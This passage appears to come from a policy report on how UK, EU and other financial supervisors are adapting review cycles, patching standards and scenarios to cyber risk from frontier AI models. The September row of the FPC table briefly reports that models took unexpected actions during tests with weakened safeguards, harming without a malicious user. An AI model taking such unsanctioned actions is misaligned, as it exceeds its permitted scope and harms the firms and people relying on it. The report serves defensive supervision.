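Alongside its warning, the ESRB promised to reassess frontier AI in its quarterly risk assessments and to consider further action when needed. If it keeps to the March and June pattern, the next two assessments will be in September and December. The promise doesn't commit the ECB to ask banks for new plans every quarter, and the ECB probably shouldn't, because banks would have to rewrite their plans before carrying out much of the previous version.

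National authorities also have to apply the same message to thousands of smaller firms. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets across the EU, supported the warning and said they were working with national authorities to clarify what supervisors expect. Consistency takes time, but without it a firm that operates in several countries could get a different answer in each about how fast it must patch.

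### The UK's statement and four committee meetings

According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee judged that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. It expected the risk to increase, potentially rapidly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. This judgement concerned the AI that firms use themselves, not AI that attackers use against them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview eleven days after the meeting and 80 days before the next one.

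The UK authorities responded before that meeting. In April, Bailey said he saw major cybersecurity risks from Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May, 38 days after the announcement (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). A fixed review calendar is therefore only a minimum. The average time between a randomly timed event and the next scheduled review is half the interval, or about six weeks on a quarterly cycle. It was longer for Mythos, which came near the start of a cycle.

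The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. Besides asking for faster patching, they told firms to take account of old systems that their makers no longer support, consider whether they had suitable insurance, and read the cyber resilience advice that the regulators had published in October 2025. They added in a closing note that the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations".

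That note probably helps to explain the speed. Authorities can restate existing duties without consulting anyone, while new guidance takes longer. On 19 November the regulators opened a consultation on guidance about managing cyber risk, which runs until 26 February 2027, almost eleven months after the Mythos announcement. But restating duties gave banks that had neglected them a reminder without a new deadline. The ECB took 53 days longer to write to its banks, but it did set a deadline.

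The FPC developed the assessment in stages over its later meetings. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) is the source for September.

| Meeting | Judgement | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Firms' use of advanced AI is not yet a systemic risk, but could become one quickly | Firms increasingly intended to use advanced AI |
| 26 June | "Significant increase" in the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses | Models could find and exploit flaws at greater scale and over several stages |
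| 25 September | Events reinforce the June assessment | Models took unexpected actions during tests with weakened safeguards |
| 19 November | Cyber and operational risks are "a more prominent threat" | AI agents and open-weight models improved, and cloud outages exposed shared dependencies |

At the June meeting, the committee endorsed the May statement but raised questions that the statement had left open. According to the Bank of England, these were how resilient smaller technology suppliers should be, how well firms should be able to recover from a severe attack, and whether firms need shared infrastructure to recover. In the July letter, Bailey wrote that stronger recovery might involve, for example, rebuilding a system from scratch in an isolated environment or using a stand-in facility that provides a minimum level of service.

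Bailey also told the Treasury Committee that frontier AI "raises the bar" for what counts as a severe but plausible scenario. Firms have to stay within their impact tolerances in such scenarios, so a higher bar makes this requirement stricter even though its wording hasn't changed. A week later, the banking trade body UK Finance (2026) similarly told its members that AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk.

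At the end of August, between the June and September meetings, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to Martin. The FSB's warning is not fully independent support for the FPC's view, because Bailey chairs both bodies.

In September the committee's reason for concern changed more than its level of concern. The incidents showed that a model could cause harm without a malicious user. Bailey proposed a response in an article on the Bank's website the day the Bank published the September record. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reports that Bailey called for rigorous testing of models before and after deployment, and thought a formal regulatory framework might emerge over time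 but was the wrong place to start. By November the whole committee had judged such testing important, including testing by specialist bodies such as AISI.

The November meeting also brought together the FPC and the two committees that supervise banks and financial market infrastructures (the systems through which firms pay each other and settle trades). This can shorten the time between judging a risk and telling firms about it, because the supervisors who instruct firms hear the evidence at the same time as the people who assess the whole financial system. The FPC concluded that better open-weight models would let attackers find and exploit flaws faster, including flaws that firms share. It also expected firms to use the same abilities to find out which of their seemingly minor flaws attackers could exploit.

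### What the sequence of judgements leaves out

The July letter lets readers check how long a supervisor's assumptions last. In it, Bailey listed several limits on the danger at the time: models struggled to operate reliably and covertly in demanding real-world conditions, they could be expensive to use at scale, and only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions. He warned that none of these limits would necessarily last.

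Within five months, the autumn attacks had shown that the limits on cost and access were weaker, while reliability against a well-defended bank remained unproven. Such lists are worth writing down because a supervisor who reread the letter in December would have had to revise most of the list and keep the rest.

The FPC's published judgements are harder to check. They have all moved in the same direction, from "potentially rapidly" to "significant increase" to "more prominent", but the committee attaches no probabilities to these phrases. Nobody outside the Bank can tell whether the November step was as large as the June one, or what evidence would persuade the committee that the risk had fallen. The ESRB's ratings have the same weakness, since they show that June was worse than March but not by how much.

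The committee could make its reviews easier to compare by reporting each time on the three factors it chose in June. In November it reported specific news about capability gains and their spread to attackers. It also noted that firms had been adapting by improving their ability to withstand and recover from disruption, but it published no figures for remediation time or the number of unfixed flaws. This is partly because of confidentiality. Bailey told Parliament that supervisors could not publish their information about individual firms' preparations, and he described the Bank's assessment only in aggregate.

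Surveys are a poor substitute for measuring how quickly firms patch. Business Quarter reports that 88 percent of firms responding to the Bank and FCA expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk over the next two years. This is evidence that firms have heard the warnings, but it doesn't show whether they patch any faster than they did in May.

The November judgement also soon became outdated. The FPC met 12 days before AISI published the "Zero Energy" results, and the Bank published the record of the meeting five days before them. Members may have known more than the public did, because the Bank works with AISI. The FPC's meetings are also unevenly spaced. The September and November meetings were eight weeks apart, but if the next one is in late March, as in 2026, the gap will be about four months. At the 4.7-month doubling time, the horizon would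 almost double in four months, compared with 1.3-fold growth in eight weeks.

### Other supervisors' clocks

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share responsibility for supervising US banks. The law generally requires them to conduct a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners follow the largest banks throughout the year, so the long interval between examinations matters most for small banks. This is a problem if small banks are also the slowest to patch their software.

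US regulators also get evidence between examinations. Under a rule that took effect in 2022, a bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer incident. Regulators can learn from these reports within days that attackers have started using a new method. But the reports arrive only after an attack has done damage, so they cannot replace tests of what models can do.

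The Monetary Authority of Singapore's technology risk guidelines, revised in January 2021, ask financial firms to carry out penetration tests on internet-facing systems at least once a year and whenever those systems undergo major changes. Testing after changes is sensible because a new version of a payment app may have new flaws. But if attackers suddenly become much more capable, an unchanged app can become unsafe without triggering an extra test. A supervisor could add another trigger, such as an announcement by AISI that a model has solved a test no earlier model could.

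The authority revises the guidelines themselves much less often. The 2021 version replaced one from June 2013, more than seven years earlier. That gap may be reasonable for general principles, but only if the authority has a quicker way to tell firms how to interpret them.

Financial supervisors do not control the cycles of the industries that banks depend on, such as electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation sets mandatory security standards for the power grid in the United States and much of Canada. Operators of the more important systems must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan for managing the risk without it. An operator can therefore take 70 days to install a patch and still comply, while an attacker with a frontier model may need far less time to exploit the flaw.

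Grid operators have good reason to be cautious, since a faulty update to a control system could itself cut off the power. In the July letter, Bailey hoped that the UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen energy, telecommunications and other critical sectors if the government implemented it well.

National cybersecurity agencies work on the shortest cycles. The NCSC, for example, responded to the "Zero Energy" results the same day. Financial supervisors can use the agencies' advice without repeating the technical work, but they still have to decide what it means for payments, lending and trading.

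### Why faster reviews do little for slow repairs

Critics often say that short review cycles speed up the wrong step. Suppose a new capability appears the day after a quarterly meeting. The committee considers it three months later and publishes its view half a month after that. Banks then take four months to write plans and twelve to carry them out. The whole process takes 19.5 months. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost 18-fold in that time.

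| Change | Total time | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 months | 18 times |
| The committee meets monthly | 17.5 months | 13 times |
| Banks carry out plans in six months | 13.5 months | 7 times |

Tripling the number of meetings saves two months, and halving a twelve-month repair time saves six. The twelve months are hypothetical, but halving the repair time saves more whenever repairs take much longer than the gap between meetings. A supervisor with limited staff may do more good by helping banks test and install patches faster than by holding more meetings.

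The criticism is weaker when firms can act quickly. A bank can cancel a forgotten access key, one of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks, within minutes of learning about it. For measures like this, most of the delay is in noticing the danger and telling firms, so faster reviews help a great deal. Frequent reviews can also correct a long project midway. A bank six months into a rebuild can still change the order of the remaining work, but after another six months it may have to start again.

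Firms can save more time by acting before the next review. Bailey wrote in July that they should not assume "the change in risk profile is static from here on". A bank that plans for stronger models than the ones its supervisor has just described won't need a new instruction after every release.

Sharing information directly can shorten several steps at once. In July the Bank set up the Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, where systemically important firms in UK-headquartered groups that have access to frontier models exchange experience with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC. If one bank finds that a model keeps producing false alarms, the others can learn this without waiting for published guidance. But the forum does not include the small software suppliers whose failure drives the FPC's middle scenario. Those suppliers have to learn these lessons some other way, such as through their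 contracts with the banks they serve and the questions those banks ask.

### How many requests can firms absorb?

Another criticism is that repeated requests wear firms out, and UK firms had a lot to read in 2026. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body that the Bank and UK Finance co-chair, held a webinar on frontier AI on 14 May, the day before the joint statement, and issued guidance in June. The FPC published its assessment in July and further records in September and November. Responses to the November consultation are due by 26 February 2027, and new reporting requirements start on 18 March. A banking group with a large euro area subsidiary may also have had to write the action plan for the ECB.

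Much of this was advice that required no reply, so the burden is smaller than the number of documents suggests. It is still real, because the people who read the documents often make the repairs too. If answering one request takes 60 working days of staff time, four requests a year take 240 days, slightly more than one person's working year. That is about half a percent of the security team's time at a bank with 200 security staff, but more than a quarter at a firm with four.

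AI is also only one of the demands on these people. The FPC acknowledges that firms must also prepare for quantum computers, which could one day break the encryption that banks rely on. Under the NCSC's timetable, organisations should plan this change by the end of 2028 and complete it by the end of 2035, and the FPC wants the most important financial firms to be ahead of that. The committee expects the AI and quantum projects to compete for technology skills and management attention. If AI reviews always take priority because they happen more often, quantum preparation may not get enough of either.

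One possible remedy is to postpone an existing request when making a new one, as the ECB did in July. When it asked banks for action plans, it moved the deadline for its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. This presumably gave banks more time for the plans, but it also meant a five-month delay in the ECB's regular data on how they manage their technology. Any new request takes time from other work, and postponing an old one at least makes clear which work is delayed.

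A better remedy is to review often but ask firms for information only when the answer could change what they or the supervisor will do. Supervisors can receive AISI's test results, NCSC reports and incident notifications without sending firms a new questionnaire. The FPC came close to this approach in September, when it looked at new evidence and concluded that this reinforced its existing assessment. Firms already acting on the July advice could carry on.

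This approach works only if supervisors already have the information they need about firms, and some of it is still missing. New reporting requirements that take effect in March 2027, more than eleven months after the Mythos announcement, are meant to show the UK authorities more clearly which outside suppliers financial firms depend on and where many firms depend on the same one. Until then, a committee that meets quarterly can learn about a new model within days of its release and still lack a full list of the banks that would stop working if someone used that model to break into a shared supplier.

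## Setting standards that keep up with a moving frontier

Frequent reviews help only if supervisors can also change what they require of firms, and formal rules change slowly. The UK's new reporting requirements, for example, will have taken 27 months from the first consultation in December 2024 to when they take effect in March 2027. The authorities published the final version on 18 March 2026, 20 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The requirements cover information about suppliers as well as serious cyber and operational incidents, and firms will report the incidents through a single portal, according to the law firm BCLP. Araullo writes in *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge* that over 40 percent of the cyber incidents firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party.

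Authorities have five main ways to avoid such delays. They can require a result instead of a method, publish guidance that they revise often, let an agency change the details of a law, write a review or expiry date into the law, or agree in advance that a certain test result will trigger a stricter duty.

| Design | What it depends on | Who updates it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based standard | The harm that a disruption causes | Each firm, under challenge from its supervisor | In force |
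| Living guidance | Good practice that supervisors have seen | Supervisors, without a formal process | In use |
| Delegated power | A number or list within a law | A minister or agency | In force |
| Review date or expiry clause | The calendar | The legislature or authority | In force |
| Capability trigger | What AI models achieve in a test | Nobody, because the test result changes the duty | Only an idea in financial supervision |

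### Impact tolerances and the moving bar

The UK's operational resilience rules are probably the clearest outcome-based standard in finance. A bank must identify the services whose failure would do intolerable harm to customers or threaten financial stability, and set an impact tolerance for each. Since 31 March 2025, the rules have required it to be able to stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. The bank chooses the tolerances and scenarios, reviews them at least once a year, and must defend them to its supervisors.

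Frontier AI may mean that these scenarios need to be more severe because, according to the Bank of England, faster and larger disruption that hits many firms at once has become more credible. Suppose a bank's tolerance for a payments outage is 24 hours. In its old scenario, attackers hit one data centre, and the bank passes because it can restore payments from backups in 18 hours. In a new scenario, the attackers also hit the software company that helps with the restoration, and that company has other clients to rescue first. If the bank waits 20 hours for help and then needs its usual 18, payments are down for 38 hours and the bank fails because it exceeds its tolerance by 14 hours.

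Bailey told Parliament that the UK's approach already assumes disruption will happen and concentrates on managing its impact. It can therefore apply to a new kind of attack without amendment. After the joint statement of May 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) advised firms to expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more demanding threat.

The main weakness is how much discretion banks have. A bank has an incentive to choose scenarios it can pass, and the rules attach no probability to "plausible". Two banks with identical systems could therefore choose different scenarios and get opposite results. A supervisor who sees many banks' scenarios can pick out the lenient ones, but only if the supervisor's own idea of what is plausible is up to date.

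Measuring tolerance only in hours can also miss harm. Five five-hour outages in a week each stay within a 24-hour limit, but customers lose the service for 25 hours in total. Such a week becomes more likely if firms have to patch more often. An outage on payday also affects many more payments than one of the same length on a quiet day. In October 2025, UK authorities found that the most mature firms had considered value and volume as well as duration, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

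### Guidance that supervisors can rewrite

Living guidance is advice that an authority revises as conditions change. On 19 November 2026 the PRA, FCA and Bank of England published "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk alongside draft guidance for consultation. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the draft guidance explains how existing rules apply to cybersecurity. According to *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026), the AI practices are not binding, do not form part of the regulators' formal expectations, and did not go out to consultation. The regulators can replace these practices more easily than the guidance, and the practices are also more likely to go out of date.

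The main recommendation is to move from periodic checks for vulnerabilities to continuous exposure management. Exposure includes any misconfiguration, security gap or weakness that an attacker could use, not only software flaws. Firms should start with the systems that outsiders can reach and work inwards. Continuous checks matter because a firm that scans once a month takes about 15 days, on average, to find a new weakness, while the regulators say that advanced AI can let attackers exploit one within hours or days. The broader definition also fits the autumn attacks, in which the models often found weaknesses that no patch would fix, such as forgotten access keys.

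Firms may use AI for this monitoring, but the regulators warn that an advanced model can give different answers when repeating the same assessment. If a model has a 70 percent chance of spotting a particular flaw, one scan misses it 30 percent of the time. Three independent scans would all miss it less than 3 percent of the time, though scans by the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. Someone also has to check the findings. The FCA had already published firms' observations on this in September, including on "harness engineering", the environment, controls and processes around a model that make its output useful and reliable (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

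This kind of guidance can be issued quickly because it doesn't change any rule. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, defended the approach in November, saying "Our response shouldn't always be more rules" and that firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like. Firms seem to be paying attention. Financial News reports that 64 percent of respondents to a Bank and FCA survey said awareness of frontier AI had increased management attention most in vulnerability management and patching.

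Guidance based on observed practice tends to reflect what the best firms do rather than what attackers can do. If even the best firms are too slow, the guidance will be too lenient. It may also suit smaller or simpler firms badly. For example, the practices that the UK authorities published in October 2025 came mostly from large, complex firms.

The other difficulty is that voluntary advice can gradually become less voluntary. When the authorities published the practices in October 2025, they encouraged firms to review them (Bank of England, *Effective practices*, 2025). Seven months later, the joint statement on frontier AI told firms they should read and consider the practices. After a serious incident, a supervisor might well ask why a bank had ignored them. This gives the guidance some force, but firms never had a formal chance to object to it.

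Internationally, the Financial Stability Board has drafted twelve "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, which FSB (2026) describes as a menu. Four cover governing AI across the organisation and eight cover the stages of developing and using it. Most therefore concern a firm's own AI, not an attacker's, although Bailey says that one on cyber risk includes early lessons from frontier models. The FSB put the draft out for consultation in June and said in July, in a presentation of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), that it did not intend to establish an international standard. Freas, Werry and Simon (2026), in *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, still expect the practices to influence supervisors. They could help a bank that operates in many countries by bringing national expectations closer together. But because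 the practices have to suit all those countries, they are unlikely to set a deadline for installing patches.

### Letting an agency change the number

A legislature can set the purpose of a law and delegate the details to a body that can change them faster. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations and add other benchmarks and indicators as technology changes. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object and can extend that period by three more. This is much faster than passing a new law, but at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time the horizon grows 2.4-fold in six months, and the Commission also needs time to draft the change first.

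Changing the threshold quickly also helps little if computing power is the wrong thing to measure, as Kaplan's disclosure suggests it may be. The power to add benchmarks could matter more than the power to change the threshold.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act leaves many details to technical standards, which the European Supervisory Authorities draft and the Commission adopts. One standard requires firms to scan the systems behind their critical functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week, and to set their own deadlines for installing patches. The authorities opened their consultation on it in June 2023, and the EU published the final text a year later.

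With a weekly scan, a firm takes three and a half days on average to find a new flaw, and up to seven. The UK's recommendation of continuous monitoring is better suited to attackers who need only hours to exploit one, but UK firms can decline to follow it. The EU's weekly minimum is binding, but it may already be too slow and takes many months to revise. Neither approach is clearly better. A careful bank would do more than the EU minimum, so the rule mostly affects careless banks, for which a weekly scan is a real improvement on a yearly one.

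The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill also relies on delegation. As introduced in November 2025, the bill would place security duties on data centres and larger IT service companies. It would also let ministers add sectors and update the requirements through secondary legislation, which takes less parliamentary time than an act. The bill matters to banks because many of them use the same IT service companies.

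Delegated powers do nothing until somebody uses them. The UK's rules for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. On 9 July 2026, Bailey still expected the first designations "in the next few days", so the rules had applied to no companies for more than 18 months. Bailey also pointed out that some important technology companies may not meet the threshold for designation.

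### Dates that force a decision

A review clause requires an authority to reassess a rule by a set date. The Commission must review the Digital Operational Resilience Act and report on it by 17 January 2028, three years after the act took effect. The report need not lead to any change.

Expiry clauses are stronger because the rule ends unless someone renews it, but they can also do damage. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they shared information about attacks. Congress failed to renew it before it expired on 30 September 2025, then took about six weeks to revive it, at first only temporarily. Hardly anyone had argued that companies should share less. The law lapsed because Congress was deadlocked over other issues, and such deadlocks are common enough that a security rule shouldn't depend on Congress avoiding them.

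A safer version lets only the number expire. A supervisor could announce, for example, that installing critical patches within seven days will count as prompt until 30 June 2027. If nobody renews the figure, the duty to patch promptly stays in force, but a firm can no longer rely on the seven-day figure and has to justify its own timing. This gives both sides a reason to renew it, since firms like having a number and supervisors would rather not argue with every firm separately.

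Any fixed date can still fall just before an important new model appears.

### Duties that a test result switches on

Triggers are meant to solve this problem, and finance already uses them for other purposes. When the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, US stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes, without a committee having to meet. CISA's three-day deadline for federal agencies is similar because it applies once a flaw meets conditions that CISA set in advance.

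These triggers respond to events in a market or facts about one flaw, whereas a capability trigger would respond to what AI models can do. For example, all banks might face a stricter patching deadline once an open-weight model completed AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". No major financial authority appears to have adopted such a rule, which fits such authorities' general preference for existing frameworks.

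The attraction is that everyone agrees in advance what evidence would change a bank's duties. Banks could then prepare, and a supervisor would not have to persuade colleagues during an alarming week that a new model was different from the last one.

How much warning firms get depends on which model sets off the trigger. If it is an open-weight model, they get none, because almost anyone can already use the capability by then. Basing the trigger on the best closed model would give them about the diffusion lag of four to seven months, minus the time testers need to publish. AISI published the "Zero Energy" result in December, and an open-weight model might match it as early as January, so firms could have little notice in that case.

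The wording of the test also matters. If the trigger requires success in at least five of ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40 percent would set it off by luck 37 percent of the time. Requiring at least 20 successes in 40 attempts lowers that chance to 13 percent. The extra attempts are affordable, because AISI paid about $46 for each of GLM-5.2's attempts on "The Last Ones", and at that price 40 would cost less than $2,000. The token budget is harder to agree on, because banks facing an expensive new duty would have an incentive to argue for a small one.

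Better statistics would not help if the trigger measured the wrong skill. GLM-5.2 stalled early in "The Last Ones", but the autumn attacks with cheap open models took much less skill than completing it, so the trigger could easily have stayed off while attacks increased. The trigger could also go off unnecessarily, because a model that completes an undefended range may still fail to breach a bank.

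For these reasons, a test result is probably more useful for starting an urgent review than for changing a duty directly. This is somewhat slower, but a flawed test would then lead to a few wasted meetings rather than a year of unnecessary work at every bank.

### One patching standard, written three ways

Suppose a supervisor wants to limit how long critical flaws stay open. When it writes the rule, attackers typically need ten days after a patch comes out to build a working exploit. It could write the rule as a fixed number, as an outcome or with a trigger:

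- **Fixed number:** install critical patches within 14 days.
- **Outcome:** fix or shield a critical flaw before attackers can use it.
- **Trigger:** install critical patches within 14 days, or within seven once official measurements show that attackers typically need less than seven.

Shielding a flaw means preventing attackers from reaching it without fixing the flaw itself, for example by blocking certain traffic or disconnecting a system. If a firm that hasn't shielded a flaw takes R days to install a patch and attackers need E days to build an exploit, the firm is exposed for R − E days, or not at all if R is smaller than E.

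Now the attackers' time halves, from ten days to five. The table assumes that firms use all the time they have.

| Version | Exploit takes 10 days | Exploit takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Exposed for 4 days | Exposed for 9 days |
| Outcome | Not exposed | Not exposed if the firm notices the change, or exposed for 5 days if it still works to ten |
| Trigger | Exposed for 4 days | Exposed for 9 days until the shorter deadline applies, then for 2 |

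Under the fixed deadline, exposure more than doubles and every firm still complies. Each further halving of the time attackers need then adds less exposure. If exploits take only 12 hours, another halving adds just six hours to an exposure of 13 and a half days. A fixed deadline therefore becomes outdated fastest when attackers need about as long to exploit a flaw as firms are given to fix it. Once exploits arrive within hours, as the ESRB believes they now can, a 14-day deadline has already lost most of its value, and further AI progress can hardly make it worse.

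The outcome version works best in theory. It tightens without an amendment, and a firm can comply even when testing a patch takes longer than attackers need, by shielding the system in the meantime. But the firm has to know that five days is the new figure, and most banks can't measure attackers' speed themselves. A supervisor could help by publishing an estimate, and the cybersecurity agencies already have much of the information it would need.

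The trigger works in this example because the halving crosses the seven-day line. If attackers' time had fallen from 16 days to eight, the trigger would not have gone off, and firms would have gone from no exposure to six days of it. Even when the trigger goes off, if testers need two months to confirm the change and firms get three months' notice, the old deadline stays in force for five months, and by then attackers may be faster again. The supervisor could avoid these gaps by setting the deadline with a formula, such as 70 percent of the attackers' measured time. That gives firms seven days when attackers take ten days, but only a little over eight hours when attackers take 12 hours, which for many bank systems would mean installing patches with almost no testing.

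### Faster patching and the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software on customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines had to be repaired by hand, so airlines, hospitals and banks took days to recover.

This outage is a warning against fast patching, as people often say, though the update was meant to help the software recognise a new method of attack, not to remove a vulnerability. CrowdStrike's investigation found that the update used 21 input values where the software supplied only 20, an error that the company's checks had missed. The company had also sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had started with 1 percent of the affected machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million,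 and could then have halted the rollout.

The outage is therefore stronger evidence against updating everything simultaneously than against acting quickly. A bank can install a patch on a few less important machines within an hour, watch them, and move on to the rest the same day. The November effective practices encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly "hot patching", which removes one reason for delay by updating a system without interrupting its service. The patch itself can still be faulty, though, and a firm that automates installation without staging it risks a smaller version of the CrowdStrike outage.

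Speed still has a cost, because some faults appear only after days of testing. Suppose a patch has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an outage after one day of testing and 0.1 percent after seven days or more. Each day of exposure to a working exploit carries a 0.1 percent chance of a successful attack, and an attack and an outage are equally bad. The approximate total risk for each patch is then:

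| Install after | Exploit on day 10 | Exploit on day 5 | Exploit on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 14 days | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

On these invented numbers, seven days is best when attackers need five or ten days, and one day is best when they need none. A supervisor who cut the deadline to one day as soon as attackers got faster would have made things worse, but never cutting it below seven would eventually be a mistake too. Real figures would differ between a public website, which attackers can reach immediately, and an internal settlement system, where an outage might be much worse than the average attack. A single deadline for both is hard to justify. CISA's directive instead bases deadlines on how exposed each flaw is. A deadline for banks could also allow an extension when testing finds a fault, as long as the bank shields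 the system while it waits.

### Can supervisors enforce a broad duty?

UK supervisors can sometimes punish firms for breaching outcome-based standards, though critics say such standards are too vague to enforce. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The FCA and PRA fined TSB £48.65 million for poor management of operational risk. They relied largely on broad duties to organise the business responsibly and manage risk, because no rule set out step by step how to carry out such a move.

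But the fine came in December 2022, four years and eight months later, and only after customers had suffered. A missed 14-day deadline would have been far easier to prove, and a supervisor could have acted on it before anything went wrong. BCLP says UK regulators have not yet used their full powers over poor cybersecurity, and expects that to change.

A broad duty can be easier to enforce in advance if firms write down the reasons for their decisions. The joint statement asked firms to consider AI-enabled defences, and Baker McKenzie recommends that they document why they decided to use them or not. Firms could do the same for patching. If a bank records why it thought it could safely take 12 days to patch a particular flaw, a supervisor can read the explanation months before any attack and object to it. The bank also can't later claim to have weighed a risk that isn't in its records. This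 means more paperwork for the same security staff, so it makes sense only for the flaws that matter most.

### What smaller firms can manage

Outcome-based standards are hardest on firms without specialists. A large bank can assess whether its defences would stop an attacker, but a small firm often can't, and may have to pay a consultant to do it. Following an instruction to install a patch within seven days is much easier. The Financial Policy Committee has noted that the cost of cyber resilience can be a significant barrier to growth for smaller firms, and thinks frontier AI may strengthen the case for practical support and shared defences. It has welcomed work by GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, on a blueprint for a national cyber defence capability that would use advanced AI.

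Exempting small firms would be the simplest relief, but in its middle scenario the committee worries about small suppliers that serve many banks. It would be safer to base exemptions on how many others depend on a firm. A software company with four security staff and thirty bank clients needs strict standards, and probably help meeting them, more than a larger company whose failure would inconvenience only its own customers.

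The payment-card standard already lets firms either follow a set method or show that they meet its objective another way. Financial supervisors could copy this by requiring the same outcome from every firm and publishing a number, such as a patching deadline, that smaller firms may follow instead. They could give the number an expiry date and review it urgently if models or attackers suddenly improve. But a shared number could leave many firms exposed at once. If hundreds of small firms all patch on day seven because the supervisor said that was soon enough, and attackers start to need only two days, those firms are all exposed to the same flaws during the same five days.

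## Preparing for models that do not exist yet

Some defences take longer to build than the next models take to arrive. A bank that needs two years to replace an old payment system and starts in December 2026 will finish in December 2028. If the time horizon on cyber tasks keeps doubling every 8 months, AISI's slower estimate, it will be 8 times as long by then. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will be about 35 times as long, and if progress stops now, it will not have changed. The bank has to choose a design without knowing which of these will happen.

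Supervisors have the same problem when they tell banks what to prepare for. In their May statement, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said they expected the risks to increase as more advanced models became available. They didn't specify a level of attack for firms to plan for, so supervisors also use scenarios.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Unlike a forecast, which gives the chance that something will happen, a scenario describes an event in enough detail for people to work out what they would do. It can be useful even if nobody knows how likely the event is. When the Bank of England tests whether large banks have enough capital, it uses an imaginary recession with large falls in asset prices. It stresses that this "is not a forecast", according to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*.

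Spain's central bank likewise considers what would happen if AI became highly capable at cyberattacks (Banco de España, 2026). It says this would bring more synchronised waves of attacks on technology that much of finance shares with other sectors, and might interrupt payments.

Supervisors who use scenarios still have to judge probabilities, because anyone can imagine more disasters than banks can afford to prepare for. Preparing for one implies that it is likely enough to be worth the expense. Opinions about this can change quickly. Tuominen (2025), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in a November speech, *Improving banks’ resilience to hybrid threats*, that a few years earlier a practical conference on that subject would have seemed fanciful.

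### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB ends its July note with three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity. It does not say how likely they are, and says they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use frontier models to steal from small and medium-sized banks, non-bank financial firms and companies that hold crypto-assets. Most of the banks lose little and only one fails, but some of the crypto companies go bankrupt. The attacks remain separate incidents. The wider damage comes when customers move their deposits from small banks to large ones because they fear another attack. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which drives out more money.

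In the next scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves and use them to spy on large EU banks and financial authorities. Within three months they have hidden access to most of these institutions. The banks notice anomalies but generally dismiss them as noise, and the central banks see more attacks but are still convinced none has succeeded. Payments continue as normal. Over the following years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from EU banks.

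In the most severe scenario, a state obtains a frontier model and uses it to break quietly into payment, clearing and settlement systems, while intelligence services wrongly expect attacks mainly on military, energy and water targets. When the state can no longer hide its use of the model, it attacks the financial systems all at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in. Backup arrangements can't absorb the attack, and the whole EU financial system suffers severe damage.

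A bank that prepared only for the worst of these scenarios could still do badly in the others. Fast recovery is vital when payment systems go down, but it does little against a spy who leaves everything running. Better patching would prevent many of the thefts, but it wouldn't stop a state that exploits flaws nobody else has found.

The scenarios are also limited because, in all three, EU institutions lack authorised access to comparable models. That was a reasonable worry in the summer of 2026, but it means the scenarios don't cover what happens when defenders have the same models as attackers. None of them begins with a faulty emergency patch either, although the ESRB discusses that danger at length in the same note.

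### Stress tests and rehearsals

The ECB had already tested banks against a severe cyber scenario in 2024. It asked 109 of them to assume that all their preventive measures had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases behind their core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire about how they would respond, and 28 also had to run an actual recovery test and host a visit from supervisors. The ECB found that banks had recovery plans but needed to improve them, including how they estimated their losses and assessed their dependence on outside technology suppliers.

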